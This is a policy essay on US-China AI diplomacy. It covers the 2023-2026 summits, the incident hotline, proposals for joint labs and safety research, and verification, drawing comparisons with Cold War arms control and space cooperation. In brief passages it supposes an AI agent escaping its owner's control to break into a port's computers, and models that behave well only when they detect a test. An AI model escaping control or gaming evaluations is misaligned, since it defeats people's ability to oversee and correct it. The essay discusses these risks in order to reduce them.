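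The Cox report suggested that the exchange had allowed uncontrolled contact between weapons scientists. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Livermore laboratory, disputes this, stating that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Livermore took part in the exchange and Hecker helped create it, so both had a reason to defend it. Still, Hecker notes that in nearly 30 years nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

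The programme stopped in 1999, and China cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years. Cooperation on securing civilian nuclear material later resumed, including work to protect radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the weapons scientists mostly did not take part. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier exchange had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons programme, could get officials to agree only that it had been legal.

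## What can confidence-building measures between the United States and China do for AI?

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since 2023 without agreeing to limit any model, chip or weapon. They have declared that humans should keep control of certain decisions, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These measures would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification.

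### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | One round of talks, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear use |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, then Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue; incident channel |
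| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Understanding on humans and military AI, as described by the US Treasury secretary |

In Geneva the two sides mostly traded complaints, the Americans about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. They did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement did not cover the earlier stages, such as detecting an attack, choosing targets and advising commanders, where armed forces have the most use for AI. Charlie Andrade argues in a student essay for China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), that the statement, though brief and non-binding, went further than any deal Washington and Beijing had made on another common problem since about 2009. That is too generous, since they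 announced their climate targets together in 2014.

AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would draw up a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead in AI. But the White House left AI out of its fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers trade boards, aircraft and beef. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo from the same period that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

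In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to the newspaper Sing Tao (2026), Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline and wanted a common understanding of major risks, such as losing control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Days later Trump received Xi in Washington, and each government published its own list of results. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the AI dialogue and the incident channel are together the seventh of eight items.

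The two lists use different names for the subject. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's English text keeps "AI". The name matters if it affects what the channel covers, because a crude drone that fires on the wrong ship is an AI incident but does not involve superintelligence. Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

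The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI as a threat to innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). On 20 November Bessent said the two had nevertheless agreed that military decisions using AI should involve humans, and counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his description is accurate, the understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons but requires less than the one reached in Lima, because a person can take part in a decision without controlling it.

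It is unclear whether the formal dialogue met in November. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026) still said the next session would be in November, but no public report of one had appeared by early December.

### An incident channel and advance notice

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) describes the workshop's proposals, which include hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content and joint exercises. The paper addresses the risks that people will believe faked material is real or be wrong about who, or what, made a decision.

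A hotline mainly helps correct mistakes about who made a decision. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its owner's control and breaks into a Chinese port's computers. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers and might well conclude that Washington had ordered it. Over the hotline, an American official could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it and that the company was trying to stop it.

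Beijing would have reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the intrusion is deliberate, and expect an innocent government always to deny it and a guilty one to deny it 80 per cent of the time. A bare denial would lower their estimate only from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), or about 44 per cent.

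Suppose the message also includes the addresses the agent is using and a way to block it. A guilty government would reveal that only perhaps one time in ten. The same calculation then puts the probability that the sender is guilty at 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the two governments should agree in advance on the technical details a warning must contain.

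The American official would also have to know about the escape. The 1963 hotline connected two governments that controlled their own missiles, but private companies run most of the advanced AI systems. A company would have to notice the problem and report it to its government before that government could warn the other, so each country's reporting rules would limit how quickly it could send a warning.

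Faked calls are another danger. Shoker and colleagues cite the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to order his soldiers to surrender, and they expect fakes that can hold a conversation. The designers of the 1963 hotline chose teleprinters over telephones because leaders could read a written message carefully and have it translated accurately. A written channel with agreed codes to identify the sender would suit a hotline for AI for the same reasons, and because voices are now easy to fake.

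With a channel like this, both countries are still free to build and release any system they like, and to use AI to spy on each other.

Notification covers events that a government knows about beforehand and accidents it reports afterwards. The Cold War model for advance notice is a May 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to tell each other the date, launch area and impact area of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead, so that neither would mistake a test for the start of an attack. The same rule would suit trials of autonomous ships or aircraft, which the other side can detect on radar and might misinterpret.

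Advance notice of training runs is harder to justify as a confidence-building measure. Training happens inside a data centre, so a rival won't detect anything that looks like an attack. The notice would also reveal how much compute a company was using and when to expect its next model. Governments that wanted this information would be seeking a check on each other's progress, which is a matter for arms control.

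Reports after an accident serve a different purpose, helping others avoid the same failure. Shoker and colleagues cite the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew misunderstood new touchscreen controls. The researchers could not settle which AI behaviour would count as an incident, why a rival would report one honestly, or how to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. They suggest borrowing from industries that remove identifying details from reports or send the reports through a trusted third party.

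Chinese commentators have been asking similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in October that negotiators should first agree on what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control, then settle which events each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Such rules would be considerably stricter than anything in the published texts. The article is commentary, though, and may not match Beijing's negotiating position.

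Shoker and colleagues distinguish a dangerous new ability in a model, such as skill in designing a toxin, from large-scale misuse of a model, such as a disinformation campaign. Rivals should find misuse easier to report, because a warning about a new ability reveals that the ability is within reach, and the details may help the other side develop it. Bessent hopes to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but this raises the same problem. Shoker and colleagues argue that companies can share safety research without sharing what makes their models perform well. That is true of many tests, but a test for a dangerous skill can also be used to measure progress towards it.

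### Rules of conduct and published policy

A code of conduct would govern how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet a rival's forces. Shoker and colleagues cite a proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the sea and the air. It would keep commanders from mistaking a machine's sudden turn for a hostile move ordered by the other side. The code might require unmanned craft to keep clear of crewed ones, signal that nobody is aboard and respond predictably to warnings.

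The obvious precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. If a vessel with no crew committed a breach, the victim would still see the breach but could not tell whether a human or a program had chosen the manoeuvre. Neither navy will let the other inspect its software, so a workable agreement would have to cover how the craft behaves. It would not restrict how many autonomous craft a country builds, how it arms them or what they may do to each other in a war.

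A government can publish its military AI policy to correct a different mistake. Each side may believe that the other has given machines more authority than it really has, and hurry to do the same for fear of reacting too slowly. The United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, which many other governments endorsed but China did not. China's own 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global balance. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are joint measures of the same type.

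Shoker and colleagues suggest a more technical version of system cards for defence. System cards are the documents in which AI companies describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The defence version would also explain how operators are likely to over-trust the system, so that outsiders could interpret its behaviour after an accident. They mention the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon used in Libya. Experts later disagreed about how much of the drone's behaviour a human had controlled.

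Outsiders cannot easily check such a document. Companies often describe a version of the model that they never release, and a government may have reasons to exaggerate or understate a military system's abilities. A government can also change its practice after publishing a policy without telling anyone.

Human involvement is also weaker protection than it sounds. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the most advanced air defence system of its time, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Shoker and colleagues relate that the system first identified the plane as military and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. An officer on a nearby American ship correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but assumed the *Vincennes* had better information and kept quiet. The US Navy's inquiry also found that the ship's data showed the airliner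 climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Humans made the decision to fire, so the understanding that Bessent described would not have prevented the attack.

### Did these steps follow the trade truce?

The order of events in 2026 fits the view that AI talks accompany a broader improvement in relations. Washington and Beijing first ended their 2025 trade war, then held AI talks as part of their trade consultations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under that mechanism. The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier led the two sides. The 1972 US-Soviet space agreement also came with a larger bargain over missiles and trade.

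That arrangement ties the AI dialogue to a truce that may not last. In September the two governments extended the truce by only two months, from November 2026 to January 2027, and put off their disputes over tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). If the trade talks collapse, the officials who run the AI dialogue will have no other reason to meet.

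Lima fits accompaniment less well, because there was no trade bargain in November 2024. Within weeks of the statement, Washington tightened its controls on chip exports and Beijing banned the sale of gallium and germanium to the United States. But Lima did follow an improvement in political relations. A year earlier, Biden and Xi had restored the military contacts that Beijing cut in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither government publicly disowned the statement during the trade war of 2025, though keeping it required no action from them.

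By the weapons test, neither country has shown restraint, since both armed forces are still adding AI to their systems. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". The private records that would show what decision-makers really expected are still closed. Bessent's public statements suggest mixed motives, since he has spoken of avoiding misunderstanding and of the importance of keeping the American lead.

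The longer history of such measures suggests that their timing depends on politics. The 1963 hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. In August 1975, two weeks after Apollo–Soyuz and at the height of détente, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which called for 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement in Poland, the Soviet Union held an exercise with about 100,000 troops, and the United States complained that the Soviet notice left out required details. The measure was thus weakest during a crisis, when Poland's neighbours most needed it. Stricter rules, including inspections, came in 1986, after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

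Shoker and colleagues, drawing on work by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argue that confidence-building measures can start small and develop into formal rules, which helps when trust is low. The exercise notices developed this way, but only once a new Soviet leader wanted them to. The hotline is better evidence that an existing measure can survive bad relations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to upgrade it in July 1984, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, because each still needed a way to reach the other.

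An independent effect would therefore show up when relations deteriorate. If the trade truce ends in January and officials still exchange messages about AI incidents, the channel will have become more than a by-product of the truce. Stronger evidence would be either government using the channel to admit an embarrassing failure it could have hidden, as Soviet engineers did when they explained their Soyuz accidents to NASA. The best proof would be a record showing that a message changed the minds of officials who had suspected an attack. Such records usually stay secret for decades, so outsiders may have to judge by whether the channel stays in use.

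### Empty words, cover for a race and unanswered calls

Critics can fairly call the Lima statement empty, because neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide on nuclear use. The statement may become useful later, if AI makes it tempting to shorten the time a president has to decide. An officer who opposes a system that would do this could then cite the head of state's promise. This modest benefit would be larger if the two governments said which systems the promise covers.

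Talks can also help a government that is racing avoid pressure for real limits, because it can point to them as proof that it is acting responsibly. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. There is no sign that he would have accepted limits without the channel. Confidence-building measures were made for rivals who intend to go on competing, but they do harm if officials start to offer them as a substitute for limits they would otherwise have negotiated.

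The most serious objection to a hotline is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese military refused a call from Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage and such calls as normalising brazen behaviour. Another thought that American officers try above all to avoid escalation, while Chinese officers try to avoid blame for making a mistake or bringing bad news to their superiors.

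This counts against Andrade's argument that a notification channel would enforce itself because both countries are vulnerable to an AI accident. Both were also vulnerable to a clash in 2023. A shared danger gives the two governments a reason to set up a channel, but the officer on duty may still lack permission to answer.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing talk regularly before they need to. Routine contact would help most with the fear of blame. On the Cold War hotline, operators at both ends exchanged test messages every hour, so answering was never a political decision. An AI channel could follow the same practice, with a rule that the receiving side must confirm each message within a fixed time but need not comment on it. A junior officer could send that confirmation without asking anyone. Joint exercises, which the 2023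 workshop also proposed, would show each side how the other decides whom to tell.

These measures would not help if Beijing's leaders broke off contact in protest, as they did in 2022. American negotiators could reduce that risk by moving the AI channel out of the trade talks and into permanent technical offices, whose contacts governments have less reason to suspend in protest. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

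Shoker and colleagues warn that with three major military powers, one may have an incentive to exploit crisis messages between the other two. Russia, for example, could stage an AI intrusion that appeared to come from an American company, leaving Washington to deny it.

The American and Chinese militaries also need better crisis communication, because the accidents most likely to start a fight would involve drones or ships. In September they promised only to conclude a memorandum on it "as soon as possible".

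## What kind of joint AI project could rivals run?

Unlike a hotline, a joint project would have Americans and Chinese build, test or study something together. The proposals range from one laboratory that would make a single model for both countries to regular meetings where experts compare methods. The American and Soviet governments could accept Apollo–Soyuz because their engineers shared so little, which is also why it did nothing to restrain their weapons. Similarly, the closer a joint AI project comes to what makes AI powerful, the more it could change the rivalry, but the less likely either Washington or Beijing is to agree to it.

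### One laboratory for two rivals

Goldstein and Salib propose sharing almost everything. They fear that if AI brings unbeatable military power, a country falling behind may attack before its rival gets it. Sharing would remove that motive, because neither country would gain a decisive advantage from a model that both had. A model is software, so the United States could give China a copy at almost no cost and still have its own.

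Goldstein and Salib want to merge two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, into a laboratory they call "OpenSeek". If the governments only promised to share their models, either could hand over a weak one and keep a better one secret. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory, so that it had more compute and better researchers than anyone else. It would train one base model, the general-purpose system produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. It would then make two fine-tuned versions, each trained further to suit one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the processing power that runs a finished model, about equally, because otherwise the one with more chips could run many more copies.

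They prefer this to disarmament because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something else, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the cures and wealth it might bring. That is a strong argument against banning advanced AI altogether, but a weaker one against narrower limits. For example, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers while the United States and the Soviet Union went on launching civilian satellites with much the same rockets.

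In Apollo–Soyuz, the two countries agreed on the docking gear and kept the rest national. The OpenSeek laboratory would reverse this, with researchers sharing the base model, which is the valuable part, and each country doing only the finishing on its own. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the researchers because they want both countries to advance together. The US government does not want that. In May 2026 Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, according to Lawder. In Apollo–Soyuz, by contrast, the Americans gave up no military lead by accepting the Soviets as equals.

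Splitting compute would be even harder. If the United States had five times as much inference compute as China, an equal split would cut its share of the combined total from five-sixths to half, so it would give up 40 per cent of its stock. American policy is moving the other way. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the goodwill of the Shenzhen summit.

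The plan also works only while the joint laboratory leads the world, and large international projects can fall behind. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the United States, China, Russia and others are building in France, was nine years late by 2025, and private companies were on course to overtake it, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out. If a private company or a secret government programme overtook OpenSeek, neither country could be sure that it was level with the other. Each would then need to check that its rival wasn't hiding a better system, which is the problem the laboratory was supposed to solve.

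Even so, this is the only proposal that would directly change the military balance. If leaders in both capitals came to believe the race would probably end in war, they might accept sacrifices that look absurd today. The nearest precedent in space is the 1993 merger of the American and Russian station programmes, which came after the rivalry had largely ended.

### Safety work in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes much less. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Officials and outside experts would meet to share warnings of new threats and good practices for testing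 AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control.

Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have worked longer on the safety of frontier models, while China has more experience regulating AI. It requires models to be registered and tested, and has rules for labelling AI-generated content and for chatbots that act as companions. Sheehan does not want Washington to copy these rules, many of which conflict with American ideas of free speech, but he thinks American officials could learn from how the system runs.

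The hard part is deciding which methods to share. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would want even an adversary to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so the figures only illustrate the judgement involved. They also leave out who already has the technique. If American companies already use it, sharing it makes China's models 2 per cent more capable, while the United States gains only a less accident-prone rival. Where a technique seems too risky to share, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

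None of this requires either side to trust the other's intentions. Sheehan argues that long technical conversations show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which helps predict what it will do. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials similarly argue that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can read that argument too, so they have a reason to say less in such talks.

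Sheehan also wants to keep the talks free of bargaining. If China offered more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, he would refuse, because he thinks half-hearted safety work done as a concession would fail. The 1993 bargain over India's rocket engines is consistent with his view, because Russia promised to withhold a particular technology from a particular buyer, and Washington had some means of observing whether it did. Good safety research takes years of effort, which a government could pretend to make.

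Safety in parallel passes most of the tests that joint spaceflight suggests. It keeps everything important national, it does not require equal partners, and the dialogue agreed in May gives it political cover. But it resembles the failed space agreement of 1962 more than it resembles Apollo–Soyuz. The Soviets lost little by neglecting the weather data they had promised in 1962, because nothing else depended on it. Apollo–Soyuz had a launch date, hardware that had to fit and crews who would be in danger if it did not. Sheehan's exchanges would need something similar, such as the specific tasks that NASA insisted on in 1971. He concedes that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

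### Which topics are safest to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, compares the risks of working together in four areas. For each area, the researchers considered whether joint work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The results are below.

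| Area | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps the rival? | Exposes secrets? | Lets a partner do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about AI systems | Unlikely, since it mostly confirms known facts | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Yes, by hiding a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols: shared definitions and good practice | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Very little | Avoidable on most subjects | Little, but states can bend standards to suit themselves |
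| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possibly, but probably not much | Possibly, though partners could see it happening | Sometimes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, since computers suit harmful work too |
| Evaluations: tests of ability and safety | Unlikely to do so directly | Yes, if they reveal how to draw out a model's full ability | Yes for hacking, no for false or biased content | Little for shared questions, more for joint tests of real models |

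They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas and infrastructure and evaluations the harder ones, but did not advise against trying. Joint verification research matters mainly for checking agreements, while the ratings for the other three areas bear directly on what a joint project could do.

Evaluations pose a problem because testers try to find the most a model can do, and developers can use the testers' methods to improve their models. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their products. A joint project could avoid this by leaving out the techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and instead sharing the software that runs the tests or testing for less sensitive problems such as bias.

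Protocols look safe because they only record what both sides know, which also limits their value. The paper assesses risks but not benefits, so a low-risk topic may just be an unimportant one. Some protocols would still be useful. A common definition of an AI incident would help the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, and common standards for securing models would make them harder for criminals to steal in either country.

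Standards bodies have been abused. In the mid-2000s the US National Security Agency persuaded American and international bodies to approve a random-number generator for encryption that appeared to contain a hidden weakness, which would have let the agency read messages that relied on it. Working in public gives some protection. When the US government wanted a new encryption standard in 1997, it ran an open contest in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. They broke five of the fifteen, and a Belgian design won and was adopted by companies around the world. But the entrants came from the United States and friendly countries, so the contest does not show whether rivals would take part.

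### INTELSAT shared the satellites and kept the rockets

A leading country could share the use of a technology but keep back the means of making it, an arrangement between a merged laboratory and an exchange of notes. The United States did this with communications satellites. In 1964 it and other countries, mostly allies, formed INTELSAT, a consortium that owned and ran a worldwide satellite network. Members paid for the network and shared its revenue. Each country owned its own Earth stations, the large dishes that connected the satellites to telephones and television. American and British engineers taught the others how to build and run these stations, down to which books each should keep.

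But Washington restricted exports of launch technology because rockets had military uses, and until 1983 every INTELSAT satellite took off from Florida. Cheap access to the network gave other countries less reason to pay for their own rockets. France, which disliked American control of the consortium, still built its own. The American company that managed the network began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and years of negotiation cut its share to 40.

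The Soviet Union was not a founding member of INTELSAT and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik. But by 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania had Earth stations that used INTELSAT's satellites. Washington welcomed this because its own system was far ahead and Soviet use of it made Intersputnik less of a competitor. The Soviets were customers of the American-led system rather than partners in it, and the arms race continued.

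The equivalent for AI would be to let other countries use a model over the internet without giving them a copy of it or the chips that run it. Many countries might welcome that, but China has strong models of its own and little reason to depend on American ones. INTELSAT was possible partly because the United States led by years, whereas the best Chinese models trail the American ones by months.

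The comparison has other weaknesses. Satellites had fewer military uses than AI, though in 1972 Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, objected to selling China an Earth station because it would improve Chinese military communications. Hardware determines what a satellite can do, but the same chips can run a harmless model or a dangerous one. The main danger of satellite technology was that it might spread, and withholding rockets dealt with much of that danger, but an AI system might cause a disaster even in the hands of the country that built it. Rockets also cost so much that many countries might have gone without them even if INTELSAT had never existed. Most English-language accounts of INTELSAT rely on American sources.

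### Why AI is harder to share than a spacecraft

NASA hired companies to build Apollo, but it decided what to show the Soviets and could send its own engineers to Moscow. Most advanced AI, by contrast, belongs to private companies that compete with one another as well as with foreign firms. In both the United States and China, the people who know how to test models often lack authority, and the officials with authority lack the knowledge, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In the United States, the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and State departments, the National Security Agency and several other offices each have something to contribute, but none clearly controls model testing or the diplomacy. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and classification will make the results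 harder to discuss with China. Glynn Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev could settle problems by telephone because each directed his side's project, but no one in the United States or China holds a comparable position for AI.

Models are also easy to copy. The Soviets could not have built an Apollo spacecraft just by touring one, because they would still have needed factories and years of work. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, fit in a file, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model and remove its safeguards with a little further training. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that accusations of AI theft already stand in the way of cooperation. Copying would also weaken leverage. Washington could threaten to drop Russia from the station project, but no government can take back a model once a rival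 has the file, though it could still cut off the rival's supply of chips.

Unlike the docking ring, which did not improve Soviet missiles, safety research can make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. The method made models more likely to do what people wanted, which also made them better products.

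AI also has no natural equivalent of a docking system. American and Chinese models don't need to connect, so the two governments would have to invent something to share, such as a test or a form for reporting incidents. A fault would be harder to notice than one in a docking ring, because a model can pass a test and then behave badly in use.

Apollo–Soyuz also had the advantage that each country's crew entered the other's spacecraft, so the Soviets had to explain their accidents to the Americans. An AI accident could harm people in both countries, but no one would know in advance who the victims would be, and a government can put off protecting them more easily than protecting a named astronaut with a launch date.

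### Testing a public model together

Rivals could run a shared test of an AI model, which would serve the purpose the docking ring served in space. The two governments would choose a model whose weights anyone can already download, and agree on the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring. Each country would then run the test in its own laboratory on its own chips and compare results with the other, so neither would have to hand over a model or a chip.

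The comparison would reveal faults in the method. Suppose an American team gets dangerous help from the model in 12 per cent of 200 attempts, and a Chinese team gets it in 20 per cent of another 200. If both were running the same test, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. The teams would look for a cause, such as one team asking its questions in English and the other in Chinese. With only 50 attempts each, chance would produce such a gap more than a quarter of the time, so the teams would learn little from it.

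Much of what such tests require already exists. Britain's AI Security Institute and a Singaporean foundation each publish software for running them, and a network of government institutes used both in a pilot exercise. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk, so the Chinese side would already have some experience.

Critics could object that researchers would learn too little about the most dangerous systems from public models. For example, models that behave well only when they detect a test may be a problem mainly at the frontier. The best public models trail the frontier by only months, which weakens this objection but also means that some tests on them would be sensitive.

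Both governments would find it easier to justify joint work against the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. The protocol that Bessent promised in May has this purpose, and a Chinese government framework of September 2025 warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons scientists likewise worked together on guarding nuclear material from thieves, but Washington never granted a Chinese request for help with the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Washington had shared the basic design of such locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when they were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

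Interests conflict even here. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and the same Chinese framework warns that open models make misuse easier. Guarding seriously against terrorists might therefore require Chinese companies to publish less, and they would then lose customers and influence abroad.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards because some safety advances give neither much of an edge. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, adds in China Daily that an AI accident in the United States or China could bring a worldwide backlash and duplicate testing rules that would slow both countries. These are good reasons to cooperate, but Boeing and Airbus also work under regulators who can ground an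 unsafe aircraft, and no authority has that kind of power over American or Chinese AI.

Publishing research would also avoid the problem of access, because it requires no shared laboratory or exchange of secrets. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wants the two governments to declare jointly that research on aligning and controlling AI is a public good that scientists should publish. Anyone could then use the published methods, including for commercial gain, so companies would probably hold back those that improved their products.

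### What a joint project could achieve

A modest project could produce better tests, common terms and less duplicated work. Researchers could judge its success by whether a laboratory in either country changed its practice because of the other country's findings. Similar joint work is already happening. Scientists from about 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international review of AI safety in 2024. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another at Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In March 2026 the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate frontier models.

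China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that U.S.–China research on AI governance has grown while the two governments have failed to coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement. The growth benefits science, but it is weak evidence of reduced rivalry, because China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and competition between the governments has intensified since then.

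Microsoft's research laboratory in China, opened in 1998, comes closer to the joint laboratory than any of these projects. In 2015 its researchers invented residual networks, which let developers everywhere build much deeper neural networks. It also helped build the Chinese AI industry, which Washington now treats as its main competitor. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company.

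A joint project would reduce the rivalry only if it led a government to hold back something it would otherwise have built or used, such as a type of autonomous weapon or a dangerous kind of model. Shared tests could help by giving both sides an agreed way to describe the danger, much as the joint nuclear tests of 1988 did, but those tests supported a treaty the two governments had already signed.

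## How could an AI agreement between rivals be checked?

An interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, and he said he did not know. If Washington paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from restraint but neither can be sure the other will keep its word.

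The agreements of 2026 do not address this problem. The AI incident channel (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026) lets officials exchange messages but not inspect anything. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in the request.

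### What a limit leaves to see

Of the limits rivals might agree on, a limit on large training runs would give them the most to observe. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

Deployment (running a finished model) uses the same chips as training, but an operator can split the work among many small groups of them. Monitors could test a rival's public products over the internet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that those tests would miss a model the rival used only in secret, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and prepare special answers for them.

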